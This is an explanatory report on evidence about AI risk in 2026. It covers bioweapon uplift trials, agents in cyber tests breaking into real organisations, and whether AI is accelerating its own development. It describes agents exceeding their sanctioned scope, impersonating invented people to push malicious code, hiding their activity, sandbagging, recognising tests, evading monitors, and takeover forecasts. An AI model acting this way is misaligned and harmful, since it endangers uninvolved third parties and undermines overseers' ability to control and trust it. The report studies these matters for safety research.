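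People closer to the official view reply that the models tested in the trial are out of date. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and many more have followed. They also argue that the mid-2025 models gave bad advice that later models would not.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked that argument against the participants' conversations and notebooks. In the DNA task, 60 people in the AI group had asked for materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, which made it look as if poor lab skills had held back the other 44.

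But many of those 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Others used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate at the physical step may have been as high as 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions much better.

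The reanalysis gives a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it doesn't measure that uplift, because nobody in the trial used a 2026 model. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been more capable than the rest, so beginners who chose correctly only because a better model helped them might succeed less than 41% of the time in the lab. Better advice about which DNA to use also would not help much with growing cells or handling equipment.

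The design therefore supports the sceptics only in the claim that mid-2025 models gave average beginners no large uplift. The official side is right that this result cannot be assumed to hold for later models. But that only makes the effect of later models uncertain, and anyone who claims that today's models give beginners a large uplift in the laboratory still needs a trial that shows it.

So far nobody has published a laboratory trial of beginners with 2026 models. Active Site planned a follow-up for later in the year, which could use the first trial as a baseline, but it would need many more people to settle the main question. By the usual formula, a trial needs more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as last time, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2%. Easier tasks or a longer trial would reduce that number, because more people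 would finish. A trial of the original size would still be enough to detect a clear effect if a third of the AI group completed the same core sequence.

There is less public evidence about chemical weapons. All the tasks in Hong's trial were biological, and Active Site lists chemical synthesis among the skills that researchers could test later.

### What about people with scientific training?

People with scientific training may be a greater concern than beginners. A trained biologist already has the manual skills and can spot some of a model's mistakes. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, thinks people with an advanced degree might benefit more from the models.

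Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's tests of Mythos and Opus partly support her. Experts with PhDs worked much faster with the models than with the internet alone, and wrote better instructions for complex virology experiments. But every set contained at least one error that would have made a real experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas. A real team could find such errors by trial and error, which a test of written instructions does not measure.

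Better studies of expert teams would be valuable but difficult. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define when the work is new. Such studies could also produce dangerous knowledge.

### How the developers rate their models

Companies have to decide on safeguards without waiting for such studies. In 2025 Anthropic ran a small trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some also with Claude, with its safeguards off. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), after this and other tests the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave serious help, and released it with stronger safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no such trial for the six other companies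 it examined.

OpenAI has treated its most capable models as "High" in biology and chemistry since July 2025, also as a precaution. At that level, a model might give beginners meaningful help with making known weapons. Hong's trial was still running when OpenAI made this decision, but the result left a doubling of success quite possible. A company that promises to act unless it can rule out meaningful uplift would therefore still have to act.

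Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. The second concerns novel weapons. In June 2026 the company judged that Mythos 5 had passed the first but not the second. It called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers with ample resources. It came to the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

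These ratings are cautious judgements, and outsiders cannot easily check them. Anthropic lists only automated tests under the biological results in the contents list of its safety report on Claude Opus 5. Hong's trial suggests that high scores on automated tests may overstate how much a model helps a beginner. The scores may be a better guide to how much it helps a trained scientist, but no public trial shows how much better.

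The ratings also describe models without their safeguards, while the public gets a more restricted version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and that Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards against certain tasks in high-risk areas such as biology.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

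On 24 October 2026 the British government announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and £120 million more for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The lab will be an independent non-profit. It will first work to detect new biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster, according to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports a further £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures.

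This is a sensible way to spend money when nobody knows how much AI helps people make these weapons. Earlier detection and faster vaccines would also help against natural epidemics, so the lab could be worth its cost even if the sceptics are right about weapons. They would help much less against a chemical attack, which does its damage before anyone could develop a new vaccine or treatment.

The lab will also depend on the companies whose models cause the concern. OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised up to £200 million, mostly as credits for using their own models. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they give researchers a reason to build on those models. This dependence matters less for designing vaccines than it would for judging whether the models are safe, which remains AISI's job.

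The lab's planned research and budget are not aimed at measuring uplift. Another laboratory trial would be cheap by comparison. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than 2% of what the government has promised the new lab, though it took four people more than a year. The METR post proposes running such trials about every six months and identifies skilled staff as the main shortage.

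## Are more capable models harder to keep under control?

An AI agent that works through a long task by itself can do harm nobody asked for, whereas a model can help with a cyber attack or a biological weapon only if somebody wants one. Until 2026, nearly all the evidence about this risk came from staged tests and was fairly reassuring.

By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems, partly to look for two abilities that would help a model evade human control. One is self-replication, which means a model copying itself to other computers. AISI tests it in parts, such as passing a financial company's identity checks or buying computing power. On 11 such tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. The newer models were good at obtaining money and computing power but much worse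 at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. In a real attempt, a model would have to complete all the steps in a row without anyone noticing, so its chance of success would be far below 60%.

The other ability is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide a skill. Some models could do this when testers told them to, occasionally well enough to fool an automated monitor. AISI had not seen any model sandbag or try to copy itself unprompted. But its detection methods for sandbagging worked less well on larger models with complicated tasks, so it could have missed some cases.

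### What agents did in the summer of 2026

About 700 of OpenAI's roughly 1,200 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their cyber skills. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that the agents should have been working in isolation but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had approved. METR believes the main aim of the attack was to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

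Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In each, the model's task was to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The models also ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.

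Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for more cases and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found nothing else as serious. The size of the search is reassuring, although a Claude model may not be the best judge of other Claude models.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had been testing seven models on two cyber ranges, in 122 runs. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

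| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on somebody being alert.

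The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, faulty instructions also made it look as if the exercise had no legitimate solution. But Mythos 5 sometimes acted this way even when it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

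The 19 actions were also not all independent. Most came from a single agent's sustained activity. Agents in later runs found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left in public, so those runs are weaker evidence of what the model would have done alone.

On the same day as AISI's report, another independent tester reported similar attempts by Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent opened public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The Medicare case shows that a government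 system was among the targets, but it provides much less evidence about why agents do such things than the incidents for which testers have published their conditions and counts.

### AISI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra

After its own incident, AISI studied similar behaviour in a simulation that could not affect real systems, again with the cyber classifiers switched off. It gave the agents a security task and a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. The testers then looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

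GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were part of the exercise, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets.

The older models never asked for permission, but Astra often did before attacking. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, so the 29.2% figure applies to an agent that has nobody to ask. This is realistic for a company that runs thousands of agents overnight.

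AISI thought Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The main limitation it named was that the model may have noticed signs of the simulation and behaved differently because of them.

### Why good behaviour in a test may prove little

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort test results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 85% of tests, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the results AISI sent to Burnham, testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.75% of runs. In 100 runs, they would have a 47% chance of seeing none, compared with less than 1% if the model never recognised a test.

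Disguising tests better may help only for a while, because a scenario that seems realistic to one model may look artificial to its successor. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) described test scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, says that models get better at detecting tests with each generation. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), newer models more easily notice made-up data, inconsistent replies from the software tools they use, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a certain reaction.

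Agents can learn a lot about who is testing them. In another experiment that April, AISI put an openly available agent called OpenClaw into a closed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research there.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six OpenAI models' behaviour in a test with their behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The test measured whether an agent respects a warning it comes across during a long task. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, Infobae reports. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models will behave better when they recognise a test.

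The likely reason is that the models often misjudged the purpose of the test. When a model's reasoning identified the purpose correctly, it respected the warning 61% of the time. The figure fell to 23% when the model thought it was being tested on resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker, which gave it a reason to ignore the warning. In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

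*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on Anthropic models that may contradict this. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting chance to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. But the line also hinted at what the test was about, so the result may still fit Hsu and Arnesen's explanation. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

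Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's risk report for 2026 says that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Researchers usually detect this by reading a model's reasoning, but a model may not write down everything that affects its answer.

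The 29.2% from AISI's simulation could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of what Astra would do on a real network. A model may attack more freely when it treats the targets as imaginary in its reasoning.

### What apes can teach AI researchers

Before any of these incidents, *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at AISI, warned against reading too much into stories about AI "scheming", the hidden pursuit of aims that people did not set. The paper compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In a famous case, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Admirers thought she had invented a name for the swan, but she may have signed for the water and then for the bird.

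Summerfield's group thought AI researchers were making similar mistakes. The researchers relied too much on anecdotes, ran many experiments without a clear hypothesis or a control condition, and had no strong theory of what scheming is. They also described models in words that imply human motives, such as "pretend".

Experiments from 2026 largely address the complaint about control conditions. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from chosen points in its transcript and changed the evidence it saw, to test whether it would act differently. Hsu and Arnesen changed what models were told about a test, and AISI put several models through the same simulation. These experiments can show that a factor affects how a model behaves without anyone having to guess what the model wants.

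The complaint that the evidence is anecdotal applies less now that AISI has reported how many runs went normally and Anthropic has searched for cases it did not already know about. But the Hugging Face attack is still a single event, regardless of how many agents took part.

No strong theory yet explains why models misbehave, and nobody can reliably predict which tasks will cause an incident. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for what Mythos 5 did, and its tests before release had not shown signs of misbehaviour this serious. AISI suspects that almost impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, a useful hypothesis that researchers can test.

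Researchers use words that imply motives. AISI calls its agent's behaviour deception, and METR describes what the agents at Hugging Face were trying to learn. Such words are hard to avoid when an agent invents people to win somebody's trust, but it is risky to treat them as an explanation of what the agent did.

Summerfield's warning also applies to people who attribute an innocent motive to a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and in July the company concluded that the model had attacked real targets because it believed this. In September Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

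### Bad containment, a literal mind, or aims of its own?

Poor containment explains how some of the agents reached their victims. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. AISI's testers had allowed internet access, so no barrier failed there. But an open connection does not explain why an agent used it to deceive someone, especially when 112 of AISI's 122 runs involved no unsanctioned action. If containment and unclear instructions were the whole problem, such actions would stop once the task was solvable and the instructions named the permitted targets. In AISI's simulation, naming the targets did not stop them completely.

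Most of the behaviour is better explained by models pursuing the assigned result too literally. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for solving the task, so the agent can learn to keep going when a sensible person would stop and ask. The agents at Hugging Face focused on how their test was scored. In Anthropic's incidents, the models worked only on the exercise, and some tried to abandon it.

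In Anthropic's experiments, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. By contrast, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often in its reasoning when the environment looked more real, but its actions changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise a real system, which suggests that the task itself had biased the model's reasoning.

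To test this explanation further, researchers could give an agent the secret text halfway through the exercise. An agent that is pursuing only the result should stop there. They could also vary the reward in training to see whether models trained to stop and report when a task is impossible commit fewer violations.

The most worrying possibility is that a model has aims of its own. AISI's agent did things one might expect from such a model, but they all served the exercise it had been given. When somebody publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. In its own incidents, Anthropic found no models pursuing goals beyond the assigned task or trying to avoid oversight.

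It did find that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This makes the model's account of itself less trustworthy, but it is weak evidence that the model has a separate aim. The evidence would be much stronger if a model worked towards the same unrequested goal in many unrelated tasks, accepted lower scores to do so, and did it more often when it saw signs that nobody was watching. Nobody has reported this pattern, but it is hard to test for because a model with such a goal would have reason to behave well whenever it recognised a test.

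Which explanation is right matters less to the victim than to the people who must fix the problem. Companies can repair a badly isolated test environment in days, but changing what training rewards takes longer. A model with stable aims of its own could resist correction, which is the main worry of people who fear loss of control.

### Do three models make a trend?

Of the three OpenAI models in AISI's simulation, each newer one was worse than the one before it. If capability had no effect, this order would still occur by chance one time in six. More runs would make each model's percentage more precise, but there would still be only three models, all from one company with its own training methods.

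AISI's percentages count completed attacks, so they also depend on a model's skill as well as its tendency to attack. Suppose Astra and Sol both tried to attack in 40% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts but Sol in only 16%. The results would almost exactly match those AISI reported, even though both models had the same tendency to break rules. However, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general more often than Sol, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

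In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do on a real network. The company also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Developers can therefore change a model's tendency to misbehave, and that tendency need not rise with capability.

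In its own tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. That does not necessarily contradict AISI, because a model can improve on average but get worse in one kind of situation. A 9 September correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

To show a convincing trend, researchers would need to run the same simulation on perhaps a dozen models from several companies and count attempts separately from successes. Comparing models of similar ability but different safety training would also help. If the more capable models still broke rules more often, capability would be a much more plausible cause.

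There is somewhat better evidence that capable models are harder to supervise. Anthropic found in tests that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their reasoning when instructed to, though perhaps only on simpler reasoning tasks. It found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text.

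Greater skill also makes each failure more serious. An agent that ignores its limits but can barely program is mostly a nuisance to its owner, while one that can get past a network's security may harm people who aren't involved in the test. So the danger can grow even if newer models break rules less often.

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico linked the decision to the kind of behaviour AISI had seen in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model, but the tests could not protect anyone from what the model's agents might do inside the company.

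## Is AI speeding up the making of its own successors?

Much of the work agents now do inside AI companies is research on the next model. AISI's letter to Burnham focused on this because, if AI shortens the time between models, it also leaves less time for safety research on each one.

Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to develop and a new generation of models arrives every ten months, the gap before Google's latest. One new generation appears before the safeguard is ready. If AI cuts the gap to five months, three appear. If AI also halves the time the safeguard needs, only one does. So it matters how much of AI's help goes to safety work. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, and that the share was 12% for research AI itself carried out.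 The company called these figures conservative because when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

### Helping, leading and self-improvement

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this process can involve many agents, human researchers, automatic tests and computers, and does not require a program that rewrites its own code. It becomes a loop when the improvements from one round help produce the next, so an AI model that helps with research is not enough to show that the loop exists.

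Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Epoch AI's scale for how much of a task AI does, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

- At AL3, AI "collaborates". It can do large parts of a task under close direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads". It completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use.

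Suppose a training run keeps crashing. A model at AL3 might rewrite the code that a researcher points to. At AL4, the researcher asks the model to find and fix the fault, then checks the result. At AL5, the researcher might learn about the crash only afterwards, if at all. Reaching AL5 on a few tasks like this one would still fall well short of recursive self-improvement.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

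Anthropic's 26% figure for August, up from less than 1% in February, is for work at AL4. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the company's AI research and development, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The company's own models rated Slack messages and other internal records to produce this index. A cheerful message about a finished task may not show how much a colleague had to repair afterwards, so the ratings may be too generous. But that would explain the whole rise only if the ratings had become much more generous within six months, so the direction is more believable than the exact number. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could check a sample of the ratings by hand.

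OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, they did 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

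eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure measures how much work researchers hand over to agents, not how many people the agents could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours and accomplishes nothing still adds a workday to the figure. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI, too, used an AI agent to judge which tasks had succeeded.

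The two companies' figures are hard to compare because each company published a different measure. Judging by both, AI now seems to do a large part of the work while people choose the direction.

### Has research become faster?

More AI labour does not produce an equal increase in progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Human review of the code then became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Engineers call this effect Amdahl's law. When one part of a process speeds up, the unchanged parts take up most of the remaining time.

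For example, if writing code takes half of a ten-month project and AI makes coding eight times as fast, the project still takes about 5.6 months, which is only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, the project would take five months.

Staff surveys are also a doubtful guide to the speed-up. Anthropic's employees estimated in spring 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. METR (2026) objected strongly to an earlier survey of this kind, which Anthropic used in its February risk report. It criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately. But METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely, so the company's argument was too quick to treat partial automation as safe.

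In September Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. Two months later METR, which had access to the company's internal data, estimated that the speed-up was about twofold. According to Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration that began in late 2025, and guessed that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80%. A few months of fast progress may not have counted as sustained in September, which would make the two findings easier to reconcile. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, reports that Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025.

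METR's result is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up the making of its successors, because METR is an outside group that examined internal company data. However, it measured progress on Anthropic's own index of capabilities, using data that other researchers cannot access to check the result. The finding also covers only one company. Epoch's public index has so far shown only a hint of faster progress, from one strong model.

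Woodhouse concludes that Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. That stretches the term well beyond its usual meaning, since in August Claude still did not lead about three quarters of the company's research.

### Where the agents fail as researchers

Tests of AI research usually measure how well an agent can improve a score that a computer can check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested work closer to a scientist's job. It used the main questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not been made public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model, as well as computing for its experiments and web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as they would grade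 a submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help. Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets, then presented these weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, although neither paper met the agents' own standard.

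AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the work. In dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew AI had written them. They may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. But when one project was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, it failed in nearly all the same ways, so the original software probably wasn't the only cause.

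Both companies have released stronger models since. Other tests suggest that judgement was still a weakness in the autumn, when METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful. Anthropic's comparisons of individual research decisions were more favourable. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. But choosing a good next step may be easier than noticing, days into a project, that the whole approach is wrong.

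These failures rule out a fully automatic researcher in mid-2026, but they are weaker evidence against AI speeding up research, because a scientist who chooses the question and stops the agent when it goes wrong can still save weeks of engineering.

### When does a feedback loop sustain itself?

Whether faster research leads to an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose AI first makes research 10% faster, and each gain brings a further gain r times as large. With r = 0.5, the later gains are 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the total approaches 20%. In general, if r is less than 1, the total is the first gain multiplied by 1/(1 − r).

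| r | Total gain after ten rounds | Total gain in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | No limit |
| 1.2 | 260% | No limit |

A process with no limit can still be gradual. With r = 1, research is only twice as fast after ten rounds. If each round is a generation of models that lasts ten months, this takes about eight years, or less if the rounds get shorter. When r is close to 1, a small error in r makes a large difference to the total gain, which is ten times the first gain if r = 0.9 and 20 times if r = 0.95.

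Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of this loop with a model from the economics of innovation. They follow an improvement through three steps:

1. Research produces better algorithms. In the data they use, research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year, so they assume that 1% more effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency.
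2. Better algorithms make models more capable. An extra 1% of efficiency adds about 0.065 points on Epoch's index.
3. More capable models add to research effort. Nobody has measured this well.

The loop can sustain itself without more people or chips only if each point gained on the index leads to about 15% more research, which is enough to produce another point (15 × 0.065 is roughly 1).

To estimate how near the companies are, Cunningham's team started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported were right, productivity would have risen by about 9% per point. Each point would then lead to about 0.6 of another, so r would be 0.6 and an initial gain would grow to 2.5 times its size.

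The fourfold figure is probably too high. If the gain over the same 16 points were only twofold, it would be about 4% per point, and r would be about 0.3. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the latest return would be more than 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues' result is fairly good evidence that the loop was too weak to sustain itself over the period they studied. But they think the return has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, so their result is not a safe basis for a forecast about 2027.

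Ramez Naam thinks the loop is weaker still. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that it would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If his "strength" means the same as r, then r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the later gains together equal at most a quarter of the first. He reads OpenAI's figures as evidence that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, and he expects each increase in capability to speed up research by less than the one before. He also saw no sign in September that overall progress had accelerated, though METR's November finding has weakened that argument. Naam wrote that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

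Economists disagree about diminishing returns too. According to Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and they conclude that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that if AI automated AI research, the feedback could be strong enough to overcome this difficulty. The historical record can't settle the disagreement because people did nearly all the research for most of that period.

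### Scarce chips, slow experiments and easy targets

Experiments use much of the computing power that AISI's directors thought might run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They also cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. If so, a company could have an excellent new method and still need more chips before the method made much difference.

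Companies can spend revenue from better models on those chips, which creates a second feedback loop. This loop is slower because it depends on building factories, power stations and data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Progress may also come in spurts. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, while other parts of training may have room for a hundredfold improvement. AI could quickly use up the easy gains, and progress would then slow until AI learned to do the harder work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about how many easy gains remain. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models have recently solved famous problems by combining great persistence with a lot of knowledge.

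Models may also get much better at optimising software without becoming equally good at everything else. Cunningham's group expects a rapid acceleration to come first in tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Reed (2026) likewise argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce a superintelligence that is good at everything.

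This is less reassuring for safety than for the job market. Breaking into a computer network also has a clear test of success, so a narrow acceleration could greatly increase the danger of cyber attacks even if it barely affected hospitals and law firms. It would matter less for biological weapons, because experiments with living cells take time and their results are harder to check.

### A warning from inside the companies

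In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks; Yoshua Bengio; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The company employees signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

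Their argument starts from the fact that a company can copy software. A few thousand people develop the most advanced models today. If AI could do all their work, a company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, and years of progress might happen in months or less. They acknowledge that a shortage of hardware, diminishing returns or the difficulty of automating everything could slow or prevent this.

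They describe three dangers. New capabilities could arrive faster than society can adapt to them, people could lose oversight of automated research and then of the systems it produces, and one company or state could turn a small lead into decisive power. Even the prospect of such a lead might provoke an international conflict. Srugim's *מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים* reports that they also warn it may be too late to act once an explosion has begun.

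People who build a technology rarely ask governments to control how fast they build it. In a separate essay that month, Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown and compulsory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Pachocki's employer still plans to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The signatories' account of present automation is worth taking seriously because they have inside knowledge of it, but that knowledge helps them much less in predicting an intelligence explosion, which nobody has seen.

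Forecasts vary greatly. In a study METR published in August 2025, AI experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%, that one measure of AI progress would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. After METR's November report, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gives a somewhat less than 50% chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027, and worries that some people are overreacting to the report. A doubling of one company's pace supports earlier dates than people gave in 2025, but it does not come close to showing that AI systems will take over within a year.

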